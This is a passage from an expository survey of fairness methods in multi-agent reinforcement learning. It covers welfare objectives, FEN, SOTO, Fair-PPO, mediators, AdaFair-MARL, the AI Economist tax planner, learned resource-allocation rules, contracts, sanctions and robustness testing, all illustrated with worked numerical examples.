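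Maximising the equality metric E alone can leave every agent with a low return, because E is 1 whenever all returns are equal. Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore set three conditions for a fair welfare function. It should rise when some agents gain and none lose, rise when a richer agent gives a little to a poorer one, and stay the same when agents swap returns. The sum of returns fails the second condition, and minimum welfare fails the first. Generalised Gini welfare meets all three if each weight is smaller than the one before. For four agents, weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16 make it equal to the average return multiplied by E.

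The choice matters most when agents differ in ability. Suppose two agents share a machine for 100 steps, and only one can use it at a time. Agent A earns 3 points per step of use, and agent B earns 1.

| Objective | Steps for A and B | Returns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100, 0 | 300, 0 | 300 |
| Nash welfare | 50, 50 | 150, 50 | 200 |
| Minimum welfare | 25, 75 | 75, 75 | 150 |

Generalised Gini welfare can lead to equal returns or to one agent getting everything, depending on the weights. With weights of 0.8 on the worse-off agent and 0.2 on the better-off one, the best schedule gives both agents 75 points. With 0.7 and 0.3, it gives A the machine for all 100 steps. The switch comes when the first weight is three times the second, because A earns three times as much per step as the other agent. A designer should therefore check the returns that a set of weights produces, even if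 the weights look reasonable.

Of the four functions, only Nash welfare keeps the same best outcome when a designer rescales one agent's returns alone. If A earned 6 points per step instead of 3, Nash welfare would still split the machine's time evenly. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) lists as an advantage of Nash welfare that multiplying all returns by the same number doesn't change the best outcome, but the other three functions share that property. According to *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026), Mandal and Gan showed in 2022 that Nash welfare is the only common fairness objective that satisfies all of their axioms. But it needs positive returns, which rules it out for many games with fines or costs.

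### Why these objectives are hard to train on

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise the total of the rewards given at each step. The utilitarian sum fits this pattern, because the designer can give every agent the group's combined reward at each step, but the other three functions don't. For example, if A earns 10 points at the first step and B earns 10 at the second, the minimum of their returns is 10, but the minimum at each step is 0. Agents rewarded with that per-step minimum would learn nothing from this episode.

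A common solution, as in the fair altruistic utility, is to weight an action's effect on each agent according to that agent's expected return. If four agents have expected returns of 10, 20, 30 and 70, an extra apple for the poorest counts four times as much as one for the richest under the generalised Gini weights above, and seven times as much under Nash welfare. Under minimum welfare, only an extra apple for the poorest counts.

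A family of functions called α-fairness weights each agent by $1/R^\alpha$, where α measures aversion to inequality. Setting α to 0 gives the sum, setting it to 1 gives Nash welfare, and raising it further approaches minimum welfare. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* tested values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in Harvest and Cleanup. Higher values generally made returns more equal, and the groups ate about as many apples as groups trained on the sum, or slightly more. But training became unstable above 1, and at 1.5 the number of apples eaten in Cleanup sometimes dropped sharply with one of the two algorithms. At that value, the poorest agent in the example above counts 18.5 times as much as the richest. If that agent is poor because it is still learning badly, its erratic results dominate everyone's training.

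It is also hard to tell which agent deserves credit for an improvement. If all the agents change their behaviour and the lowest return rises by 5, they all receive the same feedback, though perhaps only one of them caused the rise by stepping aside. The α-fair method addresses this by updating agents one at a time, in random order, with each update accounting for the earlier ones. In theory, the group's score then never falls, and training approaches an equilibrium where no agent can raise the score by changing alone. That equilibrium can still be poor if two agents would have to change together to improve it. The guarantee also assumes that rewards are positive and that agents see the full state, but in most apple games they see only part of it.

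Agents may need to remember what each has earned, because the fair choice now can depend on who received little earlier. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a single learner that serves several objectives, and finds that giving its policies access to past rewards, or letting them choose at random, makes them fairer.

Random choice also raises the question of whether to apply the welfare function to each episode or to expected returns. The α-fair method and most others use expected returns, so a group can get a perfect score without ever having a fair episode, as with equality scores computed on summed returns. Wang and Xie also point out that a group trained to be fair can still have unfair episodes in unfamiliar states.

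### FEN and SOTO

Two early methods often serve as baselines. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, argued that a single agent can hardly influence a group's minimum or spread, so they gave each agent a reward it could influence. Their method, FEN, uses

$$\hat{r}^i = \frac{\bar{u}/c}{\epsilon + |u^i/\bar{u} - 1|}$$

where $u^i$ is agent i's average reward per step so far, $\bar{u}$ is the group's average, c is the largest reward available in a step and ε is a small constant. If the group earns half the maximum and ε = 0.1, an agent exactly at the average receives 0.5/0.1 = 5. An agent 50% above or below it receives 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. A controller in each agent switches between one policy that collects reward and several that try out other behaviour, such as making way.

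In one test, four agents shared a resource that only one could use at a time. Selfish agents used it most, but at least one of them got nothing. FEN agents shared it far more evenly and used it slightly less. Taking turns unavoidably reduces total use, because the resource sits idle while agents change places.

Zimmer and colleagues objected that FEN assumes agents have equal access to resources. Their method, SOTO, trains two policies per agent, one for the agent's own return and one for the group's welfare. Agents start with the selfish policy and use the group policy increasingly often until halfway through training, since an agent has to know how to collect resources before it can share them. In a game where agents that eat become bigger and faster, SOTO with generalised Gini welfare beat FEN on both total income and the smallest return. In a simulation of nine road junctions, it achieved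 the shortest waiting times, while FEN failed to converge. Zimmer and colleagues couldn't use α-fairness in that simulation because the rewards were negative waiting times.

### Penalising gaps between groups

A designer may care less about individual returns than about whether one kind of agent does worse. Fair-PPO, the method of La Malfa and colleagues, adds a penalty to the usual PPO objective for a gap between two groups, such as slow and fast agents. For demographic parity, the penalty in the version published in 2026 is

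$$a\,|\bar{G}_1 - \bar{G}_0| + b\,|\bar{V}_1 - \bar{V}_0|$$

where $\bar{G}$ is a group's average return in the last episode and $\bar{V}$ is the average future reward that the agents' networks predict for it. The weights a and b set how much the past and the future count. This version compares group averages, unlike the earlier one, which compared pairs of individuals.

It is unclear how either term, as printed, would change an agent's behaviour. The first is a fixed number once the episode is over, so it has no gradient with respect to the policy. The second can shrink if the networks predict equal rewards, even if the agents do not receive them. Anyone rebuilding the method would need to check in the code how the penalty changes behaviour.

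In the berry game with slow and fast agents, several settings narrowed the gap between the groups. Agents earned less in these settings, but returns across the whole population didn't become less equal, as measured by the Gini coefficient. In the settings with the smallest gaps, agents spent much more time ripening bushes, which helps others, and less time eating.

The second test was a simulated hospital that receives 300 patients a day. Three learning agents choose wards, assign escorts and move doctors between wards. The patients are not learning agents. The fairness penalty compares patients who have difficulty moving to the other patients.

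| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap in reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 106 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, a = 0.25, b = 0.25 | 106 | 6.98 |
| Fair-PPO, a = 0.25, b = 0.5 | 106 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, a = 0.5, b = 0.25 | 69 | 5.31 |
| FEN | 223 | 11.76 |
| SOTO | 240 | 9.10 |

The fairest setting narrowed the gap by 22% and reduced the number of patients treated by 35%. One setting with a penalty had a slightly larger gap than PPO without one. La Malfa and colleagues tried 25 combinations of weights, so the best result may be partly due to chance.

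As in the berry game, the gap may have narrowed partly because there was less reward to share. Per 100 patients treated, the gap is 7.7 in the fairest Fair-PPO setting, 6.4 for PPO and 3.8 for SOTO, which reverses the order of the raw gaps. This correction is rough, and dividing by the patients' average reward would be better. Still, SOTO, which treats 240 patients with a gap of 9.10, is not obviously less fair than the Fair-PPO setting, which treats 69 with a gap of 5.31.

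The 35% figure is also weak evidence of how much of the total a group must give up for fairness, because the loss is informative only if the comparison group gets close to the best achievable total. The PPO hospital was far from efficient. It sent 56% of its patients to the wrong ward, and SOTO treated more than twice as many patients.

### Mediators that choose the leader

*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* leaves the agents selfish and trains only a mediator on fairness. At each stage of a game, one agent leads and the others respond, and the mediator decides who leads. It learns to maximize the lowest expected return among the agents.

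In one game, a version of Chicken, a leader that goes straight gets 7 and the follower 2, while a leader that brakes gets 6 and so does the follower. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a leader that defects gets 3 and the follower −2, while a leader that cooperates gets 2 and the follower 1. An episode has four stages. The payoffs imply these totals for two agents:

| Leadership | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
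|---|---|---|
| Same leader, always selfish | 28, 8 | 12, −8 |
| Alternating leaders, always selfish | 18, 18 | 2, 2 |
| Alternating leaders, selfish at the last stage only | 20, 25 | 3, 7 |
| Alternating leaders, always fair | 24, 24 | 6, 6 |

Simply alternating the leaders makes returns equal but low. To do better, the mediator also tracks what each agent has earned. Leading is valuable, and an agent that takes too much loses the lead at the next stage, so selfish agents learn to lead fairly.

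This incentive disappears at the last stage, when an agent has no future leadership to lose. In Chicken, an agent learned to brake at the first three stages and go straight at the fourth. The full method therefore adds the threat that the mediator can move reward from one agent to another after the last stage. With this threat, the agent braked at all four stages.

Over five runs, the full method reached the highest possible minimum reward in Chicken with both two and four agents, and came close in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also did well in a game where the leader chooses between a resource worth 5 to itself and 1 to the follower, and one worth 4 to each. When only one of the two agents had a selfish option, making the other agent the leader was enough for a fair choice. When both had one, only the full method reliably produced fair choices.

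Fairness did not reduce the total reward in these experiments because the fair choice also has the highest total in all three games (12 against 9 in Chicken, 3 against 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 8 against 6 in resource collection). Testing the trade-off between fairness and total reward would require a game where the selfish choice produces more overall, for instance 9 for the leader and 1 for the follower, against 4 each for the fair choice. The games also assume that followers respond in a known, short-sighted way, and that leading is always an advantage.

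### Setting a minimum for Jain's index

A designer can set the required fairness level as a constraint and let training find how strongly to enforce it, rather than guessing the strength of a penalty. *AdaFair-MARL* (Ekpo, Liur and colleagues, 2025) does this with Jain's index, which ranges from 1/3 to 1 for three agents. The agents carry out a simulated resuscitation, with steps such as fetching a board, compressing the chest and giving rescue breaths. Because they all receive the same reward, the constraint applies to their workload, measured by the tasks each completes.

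The agents learn from

$$\tilde{r} = r - \lambda(\tau - J)$$

where r is the shared reward, J is Jain's index of their workloads and τ is the required level. If τ = 0.85, J = 0.45 and λ = 10, the penalty is 4. The algorithm raises λ while the index is below τ and lowers it towards zero otherwise, up to a cap of 20. The table gives averages over five runs. The last column is the reported share of test episodes that met the required level.

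| Training | Success rate | Jain's index | Final λ | Level met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0 | – |
| Fixed penalty | 0.87 | 0.43 | 10 | – |
| Fixed penalty | 0.90 | 0.47 | 30 | – |
| τ = 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| τ = 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 5.6 | 1.00 |
| τ = 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 7.4 | 0.99 |
| τ = 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 20.0 | 0.99 |

Without a penalty, one agent did nearly all the work. Under the strictest constraint, the agents shared the work almost evenly, and the team succeeded slightly more often than it did without a penalty. Among the constrained settings, the success rate fell from 0.93 to 0.86 as the constraint became stricter.

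However, the last column can't be right if it refers to the same index as the third. If 99% of episodes had an index of at least 0.75, the average would have to be at least 0.74, but it is 0.67. The average for τ = 0.65 is also just below the required level. A designer who needs a guaranteed minimum should check the index in each episode rather than rely on the reported satisfaction rate.

In the strictest setting, λ ended every run at its cap of 20, so by then it was in effect a fixed penalty. Yet a fixed penalty of 30 produced an index of only 0.47. Perhaps the gradual increase helped by letting the agents learn the task before the penalty became strong, or perhaps the fixed penalties used a different formula. Training with the same formula and λ fixed at 20 from the start would separate the two explanations.

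### When agents have different owners

All of these methods except the mediator require someone who can set every agent's training objective. That is realistic for one company's warehouse robots, but not for delivery robots from competing firms. In the machine example, training on Nash welfare cuts agent A's return from 300 to 150. If A and B belong to different firms, A's owner has no reason to accept that objective.

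Even an owner that agrees at first could retrain its agent later. The equilibrium that the α-fair method approaches doesn't prevent this, because an agent that can't raise the group's score by changing alone could still raise its own return.

Owners could also misreport their agents' returns. Under Nash welfare, an owner who reports a return of 10 when the agent earned 20 doubles that agent's weight in everyone's training. SOTO has a similar weakness because its agents use each other's reported returns to decide whether to share.

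Using a mediator requires less of the owners, because their agents can keep maximising their own rewards. But the owners still have to reveal those rewards and let the mediator decide who leads and take reward away at the end. They also have to trust that its real objective is the announced one.

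## Adding taxes, allocation rules, contracts and sanctions

A designer who can't control the agents' training objectives may still be able to change the rules they play under, as the mediator did by choosing who led. Taxes, allocation rules, contracts and sanctions also leave each agent selfish but change which behaviour earns it the most reward. They range from terms that a central planner sets for everyone to punishments that agents impose on one another.

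### A planner that learns to set taxes

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) trained a tax planner alongside the agents that pay the taxes. Four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house takes one unit of each material and earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Every action takes labour. An agent's reward rises with its coins and falls with its labour, and each extra coin adds a little less than the last. Skilled agents learned to buy materials and build, while unskilled ones learned to gather and sell.

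An episode lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year, it collects the taxes and pays them back to all agents in equal shares. The planner can see each agent's income, coins and materials, but not the agent's skill.

The planner's main objective is a welfare function, the total number of coins multiplied by the stretched equality metric E', which is 0 when one agent holds all the coins. If four agents hold 10, 10, 10 and 70 coins, E' is 0.40 and the score is 40. Suppose a tax changes the holdings to 15, 15, 15 and 45. The total falls to 90 because the richest agent works less, but E' rises to 0.67 and the score to 60. The planner's reward at each step is the change in this score since the previous one. Apart from discounting, these changes add up to the final score, so the planner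 can learn from step-by-step rewards even though equality is a property of the totals.

Learning takes place on two levels. The agents learn what pays best under the current taxes, and the planner learns which taxes raise the score once the agents have responded. If both started from scratch, the planner would be fitting its taxes to behaviour that was about to change. Zheng and colleagues therefore staggered the training:

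1. The agents train without taxes for 50 million steps (25 million according to the paper's table of settings). Labour costs rise gradually, because agents that face the full cost before they can earn anything may learn to do nothing.
2. The planner sets almost random taxes, with a cap that starts at 10% and rises. The agents learn to respond to many different tax schedules.
3. The planner's choices become less random, and both sides go on adapting to each other. The phase with taxes lasts a billion steps in all.

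The main comparison is with the Saez formula, which economists use to calculate optimal tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. In a simple economy where each agent makes one decision, the formula is optimal, and the planner learned nearly the same taxes. In the building game, the planner scored over 12% higher than the formula with four agents and 8.6% higher with ten. An earlier paper with the same title, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a 16% improvement.

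The planner also beat a version of the US federal income tax and an economy without taxes. It had the highest average score in all six scenarios, although its lead over the US tax was not statistically significant in one. The economy without taxes always produced the most coins and the least equality.

The Saez formula does worse than the planner in this game because it assumes that one agent's response to a tax doesn't affect the others. When the planner raises taxes on high incomes, the best builder buys less wood and stone, so their prices fall and the gatherers earn less, even though the gatherers' tax rates haven't changed. A standard statistical estimate put the elasticity at 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues used the best value they could find, so poor tuning of the formula doesn't explain the planner's better results.

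### How the agents gamed the taxes

With four agents, the planner's tax rates were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins. High-income agents learned to reduce their tax by earning little in one year and a lot in the next. Suppose an agent earns 320 coins over two years, and each year's income between 40 and 160 coins is taxed at 50% and the rest at 10%. The agent pays 128 coins in tax if it earns 160 each year, but 80 if it earns 40 in one year and 280 in the next. If the first 160 coins each year were instead taxed at 10% and the rest at 50%, the same change would raise its tax from 32 coins to 84.

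| Schedule | Tax on 160 and 160 | Tax on 20 and 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate in the middle | 128 | 80 |
| Highest rate at the top | 32 | 88 |

Under the first schedule, uneven earnings save the agent 48 coins because less of its income falls in the high-rate middle bracket. Under the second, they cost it 56 coins. This fits the finding that agents didn't game the US tax this way, since its rates rise with income. The planner's taxes scored highest despite the gaming. To prevent it, a designer could tax the average income over several years.

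The objective measures coins but not labour, so a schedule that makes everyone work much harder for slightly more coins scores higher even if every agent is worse off. Better training can't fix this. Zheng and colleagues also trained planners on a second objective that does account for labour, an average of the agents' rewards with more weight on those with low incomes. These planners beat the Saez formula by over 8% with four agents but by only 2% with ten.

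The learned taxes are also hard to explain or transfer. They changed with the map and with which agents started near the materials, and Zheng and colleagues say no intuitive explanation is possible. They also say their results are not ready to use in real policy. The simulated taxpayers share one neural network and can't hide income, leave the economy or vote the planner out.

### A rule for sharing a common pool, tested on people

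Koster and colleagues trained a planner in simulation too, but then tested it on real people. Four players share a pool that holds at most 200 units. In each round, a manager divides units from the pool among them, and each player decides how much to return. Returned units grow by 40% on their way back to the pool, and the players keep the rest as their surplus. (The main text gives the growth factor r as 1.4, but its formula multiplies returns by 1 + r, so r has to be 0.4.)

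If the manager hands out the whole pool of 200 units, the players have to return about 143 to refill it, which leaves them 57 to keep. A player who returns nothing keeps more that round but shrinks the pool for everyone.

The researchers first compared three rules. The equal rule gives everyone the same amount, which lets free riders live off the others. The proportional rule divides the pool according to what each player returned in the previous round. It permanently excludes anyone who returns nothing even once, because a player who receives nothing can't return anything. The mixed rule averages the equal and proportional shares.

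To train the planner, they recorded several hundred games between people and trained neural networks to imitate the players. The planner then practised on these simulated players, with the total surplus as its only objective. In the first test with new participants, 40 groups played under each rule for 40 rounds:

| Rule | Total surplus | Gini coefficient | Games that ended with all four players active |
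|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Lowest | About 0.1 | 5% |
| Mixed | Low | About 0.1 | 30% |
| Proportional | Highest of the three simple rules | Just under 0.4 | 0% |
| Learned | About 150% above proportional | Just over 0.2 | About 36% |

The equal and mixed rules had the lowest Gini coefficients mainly because their pools often collapsed and left everyone with little. The learned rule's main advantage over the mixed rule was a much larger surplus, as it kept only slightly more groups complete.

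The planner had found a rule that depended on the size of the pool. When the pool was low, it gave most to the players who returned most, so the pool recovered quickly. When the pool was full, it shared more equally. It usually excluded free riders for only one to five rounds, then brought them back with a generous offer.

Koster and colleagues turned this into a formula that people can understand. A player's share is a weighted average of the equal and proportional shares, and the weight on the equal share is

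$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

where R is the number of units in the pool. Someone who returned nothing in the previous round gets only the equal part, w × R/4:

| Units in the pool | Weight on equal shares | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 50 |

The exponent is so high because an excluded player needs a large offer to take part again. If the rule readmitted players earlier, when the pool was half empty, they would have too little to give back.

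In a second experiment, the formula produced about as much surplus as the learned planner, with a lower Gini coefficient. In a third, a planner retrained on more human data produced a larger surplus than the formula but shared it less equally. Players preferred the formula, which they found fairer and easier to understand. In a fourth, groups played three games in a row. The surplus grew from the first to the third under the retrained planner but shrank under the proportional rule, so experienced players hadn't learned to exploit the planner.

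A planner trained only on total surplus made people more equal than the proportional rule did, although maximizing surplus in this game doesn't require equality. A single player who received all 200 units and always returned 143 would produce the same surplus as four cooperative players. The equality must therefore come from how people responded to the planner's offers. With other players, or in a game where one player is more productive, the same objective could lead the planner to favour a few. A designer who needs equality should include it in the objective or at least measure it.

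### Gifts and learned incentives

Without a planner, agents can try to influence each other with payments. In gifting, an agent can give another agent some of its own reward at any step. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) cites a proof that gifting can't change a game's equilibria. For example, in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma followed by a chance to give, a selfish agent gains nothing by paying the other player once that player has cooperated. The other player therefore has no reason to expect a gift, and it defects. In the paper's experiments with this game, agents that could give gifts did about as badly as agents that couldn't.

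The problem with gifts is that an agent can still choose not to give when the time comes. The fixed reward sharing on which the self-interest level is based, which Guo and colleagues call reward exchange, removes this choice, but agents then also give reward to partners that did nothing to help.

Learned incentives are payments for particular actions. In the best-known method, LIO (learning to incentivize others), each agent has an ordinary policy and a second network that decides how much to pay other agents for their actions. To train the second network, the agent estimates how a payment will change the recipient's next policy update and how the updated policy will affect the agent's own future reward. It pays if the expected gain exceeds the payment. The agent therefore needs to know the recipient's policy and learning rule, or model them well.

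When only one agent can offer incentives, the result may be partial cooperation. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0. Suppose agent A pays agent B 1.5 whenever B cooperates. B now does better by cooperating whatever A does, but A still does better by defecting. A ends up with 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 and B with 1.5. Both get more than under mutual defection, but their total is 4, compared with 6 if both cooperated. If B also pays A 1.5 whenever A cooperates, both cooperate and the payments cancel.

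### Formal contracts

A formal contract makes such payments binding before anyone acts. In Christoffersen and colleagues' method, one agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents under specified conditions, and any other agent can veto it. Once all have accepted, each can still act as it likes, but the environment makes the payments automatically, so no agent can break the contract.

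For the same Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract could state that a defector pays a cooperator 1.5 points. If both defect, the payments cancel. The payoffs become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now gives an agent a higher payoff whether the other agent cooperates (3 rather than 2.5) or defects (1.5 rather than 1). Any payment above 1 would have this effect. Both agents should accept the contract, because without it they would both defect and get 1 each.

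Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If agents can see the full state, a single agent proposes the contract, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total reward. (Subgame-perfect means that no agent could gain by deviating in any state, including states that play never reaches, which rules out empty threats.) The proposer has to leave the others only as much as they would get without a contract and keeps the rest, so it does best by proposing the contract with the largest total reward.

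The same reasoning makes the outcome unequal. The contract can include a fee for signing, and agent B will accept any fee up to 2, because it still gets at least the 1 it would get without a contract. At the maximum fee, A gets 5 and B gets 1. The total triples from 2 to 6, but the equality metric E falls from 1 to 0.67.

The guarantee holds only if a single agent can propose, so letting agents take turns as proposer may not be a simple remedy. If they took turns, an agent could steer the game towards states in which it would do well without a contract, so that the next proposer has to offer it more, even if this wastes reward.

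The experiments used simpler contracts, each with a single adjustable transfer of reward. In Harvest, an agent gave reward to the others when it took an apple with fewer than four apples nearby. In Cleanup, the others gave reward to an agent for each piece of waste it removed. In a third game, an ambulance was stuck behind slow cars at a merge. The ambulance lost 100 points for every step of delay and a car lost only 1, so the ambulance could give the cars points to let it through and still gain.

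Standard training worked in the simpler games but often failed in Harvest and Cleanup, because an agent can't judge a contract before the group has learned how to play under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore first imposed random contracts and let the agents learn to play under each one. They then froze this behaviour and trained the agents to propose and accept contracts. Groups of two, four and eight agents trained this way earned more in total than selfish or gift-giving agents in nearly every game. The exception was Harvest with two agents, who had so much space that they hardly faced a dilemma.

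Three details limit what these results show. The paper reports total reward, so it isn't clear how evenly the agents shared the gains. The researchers also wrote the contract terms, so they already knew which behaviour to charge or pay for. In the second part of training, only two randomly chosen agents voted on each proposal. In a group of eight, that left five of the seven other agents without a veto, so some members might not accept the contracts the group learned to sign.

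### Learning norms from public sanctions

Contracts need an enforcer, whereas with sanctions the agents enforce the rule themselves, and the rule can even emerge from their behaviour. In Vinitsky and colleagues' work, each agent trains a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would zap the agent in view in a given situation. The classifier learns from a public record of zaps and of occasions when an agent could have zapped but didn't. Agents earn a bonus for zapping when their group would, and a penalty twice as large for zapping against the classifier's prediction.

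The classifiers and the bonus turn chance patterns of zapping into norms. If, early in training, agents happen to zap green-berry planters slightly more often than others, the classifiers learn the pattern, the bonus strengthens it, and planting green becomes a disadvantage. In the berry game, where a field grows faster the more of it is one colour, groups with classifiers settled on a main colour more often than ordinary learners did.

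Some groups ended up enforcing blue, a colour nobody preferred. Half the agents got double reward from red berries and the other half from green ones. If all agents eat the same number of berries, an all-red field gives half of them 2 points per berry and the others 1, so E is 0.83. An all-blue field gives everyone 1 point per berry, so E is 1, its maximum. Ranking the norms by equality alone would therefore put blue first, although half the agents would be better off with red and nobody would be worse off.

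The method also depends on when the classifiers stop learning. Vinitsky and colleagues froze them early in training. When the classifiers kept learning in the version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, the group's return rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once a behaviour disappears, the classifiers get no more examples of it being punished and stop classifying it as something the group disapproves of. Freezing prevents this but would also make it harder for the group to change its norm if conditions changed.

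### How a pointless rule can help enforce a useful one

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies how agents learn to enforce rules that are fixed in advance. Eight agents collect berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, when it cuts the value of later berries to 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it has difficulty learning which one did the harm.

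The researchers compared three settings: no rules, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and a taboo on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. An agent that breaks a taboo changes colour in the eyes of the others, and any agent that zaps it earns a bounty:

| Target | Effect on the punisher | Effect on the target | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has broken a taboo | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Has not broken a taboo | −20 | −35 | −55 |

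Without rules, agents never learned to avoid the poison. They learned to avoid it when the useful taboo was in place, and the group earned more reward even after subtracting the reward lost to punishments. Adding the pointless taboo made them learn faster, and the group earned even more for part of the training.

The order in which agents learn explains this result. Agents must first become good at recognising and hitting rule-breakers before rule-breaking is punished often enough for others to learn to avoid it. A second, pointless taboo gives them more rule-breakers to practise on, and the skill carries over because chasing a marked agent is the same task whichever berry it ate. To check this, the researchers put single agents in an empty room with either a berry or a marked agent. Those trained with the pointless rule were quicker to punish the marked agent and more reluctant to eat the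 poisonous berry.

The benefit was temporary. The researchers divided training into ten periods and found a significant advantage in total reward in three of them, or two after correcting for multiple tests. Once agents can enforce the useful rule, the pointless one has only drawbacks. In a 2020 preprint of the study, however, Köster and colleagues noted that some groups with only the useful rule relapsed into punishing agents that had done nothing wrong, while groups with both rules did not. They also found that the advantage tended to be greater in larger groups and when the poison was harder to identify, though neither trend was steady.

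A designer could give agents the same practice without keeping the pointless rule permanently, for example by removing it once they punish accurately. The study didn't test whether they would stay accurate after that.

### When punishment reduces conflict

Stricter punishment leads to fewer attacks only if it prevents enough violations. The number of justified hits is the number of violations multiplied by the chance that each one is punished:

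| Violations | Chance of punishment | Justified hits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 60 | 80% | 48 |
| 10 | 80% | 8 |

If violations become four times as likely to be punished, the number of punishing hits falls only if violations drop to less than a quarter of their previous level. In the poison experiment, hits on rule-breakers first rose and then fell as agents learned to comply. Results from only the early part of training would have suggested that norms cause conflict. Vinitsky and colleagues' norms made groups richer but not more peaceful, since the number of zaps didn't fall.

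Several conditions make a decline more likely:

- **Accuracy.** If agents hit rule-breakers and others equally often, following the rule brings no benefit. In the poison experiment, a misdirected hit also cost the group almost three times as much as a justified one.
- **Speed.** A learner can connect a punishment with its cause more easily if it comes soon after the violation.
- **An alternative.** The target has to be able to do something else. An agent that others punish for being ahead, or for standing near food, can't avoid punishment by following a rule.
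- **No retaliation.** If a hit gives its target a reason to hit back, as a heavy fine may do among envious agents, each punishment can cause another.

Punishment should also prevent more harm than it causes. A poisoned agent loses 3 points per berry, and a justified hit loses the group 20 points, so the hit has to prevent poisoning losses on about seven berries to break even. A misdirected hit loses the group as much as poisoning does over 18 berries.

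Researchers should plot violations, justified hits and misdirected hits separately over training, because a peace score can't show whether these conditions hold. If violations fall and then justified hits do too, the norm is working. If violations stay level while hits rise, the agents are fighting or collecting bounties.

### Who needs what information and power

| Institution | Who sets the terms | What they have to observe | What power it requires |
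|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | A planner | Every agent's income | Taking and paying out reward |
| Allocation rule | A manager | What each agent returned, and the size of the pool | Control of the resource |
| Gifts | Each agent | What the others do | Transferring its own reward |
| Learned incentives | Each agent | What the others do and how they learn | Transferring its own reward |
| Contracts | One proposer, with the others' consent | The events that trigger payments | An enforcer that all accept |
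| Learned sanctions | The group as a whole | Who punished whom, and in what situation | A way to harm others |

Demir and colleagues object that contracts and learned norms often rely on a central judge to decide which behaviour counts as cooperative. This fairly describes contracts, whose terms someone has to write and check. It fits Vinitsky and colleagues' norms less well, because each agent has its own classifier and only the record of sanctions is public. Agents that learned from only the sanctions they saw still did better than ordinary learners, though not as well as agents with the public record. No agent had to reveal its reward, which makes the method suitable for agents from competing firms.

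The need for consent also limits how far contracts can reduce inequality. In the earlier shared-machine example, agent A earns 300 points and B earns nothing if A controls the machine. This total is already the highest possible, so any contract that made B better off would make A worse off, and A would veto it. A tax doesn't need A's agreement. If A's earnings were taxed at 25% and the revenue were split equally between the two agents, A would have 262.5 points and B 37.5, as long as A kept working as before.

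Where cooperation does raise the total, a designer could allow contracts but cap the signing fee. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a cap of 0.5 would leave the agents with 3.5 and 2.5 instead of 5 and 1, and both would still sign. The cap should apply only to the fee, because a limit on all payments could block useful contracts. For instance, the ambulance has to pay the cars enough to make up for their delay.

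## Testing whether a steered population stays fair and peaceful

A tax, contract or social preference may produce a fair and peaceful group in one training run but fail in the next, or when a stranger joins. Anyone judging a claim that a method made agents fairer or less violent can look for seven tests, in this order:

1. Train several groups from different random seeds and report the spread.
2. Report all the social outcome metrics for every group.
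3. Split the results by type of agent.
4. Put the trained agents with unfamiliar partners.
5. Add a selfish newcomer.
6. Change the resources.
7. Examine the worst episodes as well as the average.

The comparison group, usually ordinary learners, has to take the same tests.

### Several training runs

Guo and colleagues show how much training runs can differ. In SocialJax, they varied how much agents value each other's rewards, from 0 (own reward only) to 1 (a common reward). At 0.5, another agent's apple is worth half as much to an agent as its own. The table gives the mean return and the standard deviation between runs for five of the nine games:

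| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 ± 5 | 93 ± 1 | 162 ± 0 | 163 ± 0 | 164 ± 0 |
| Harvest, open | 67 ± 0 | 70 ± 1 | 283 ± 42 | 393 ± 21 | 420 ± 35 |
| Harvest, closed | 71 ± 1 | 191 ± 18 | 311 ± 30 | 323 ± 18 | 338 ± 29 |
| Cleanup | 0 ± 0 | 1,260 ± 87 | 1,780 ± 340 | 1,310 ± 410 | 970 ± 90 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 ± 0 | 184 ± 27 | 299 ± 25 | 342 ± 65 | 505 ± 18 |

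Some reward sharing helped in all nine games, but the best amount varied. A common reward worked best in Gift Refinement, where tokens triple when an agent gives them away. In Cleanup, a common reward did worse than partial sharing, perhaps because agents couldn't tell which of their actions had earned the reward.

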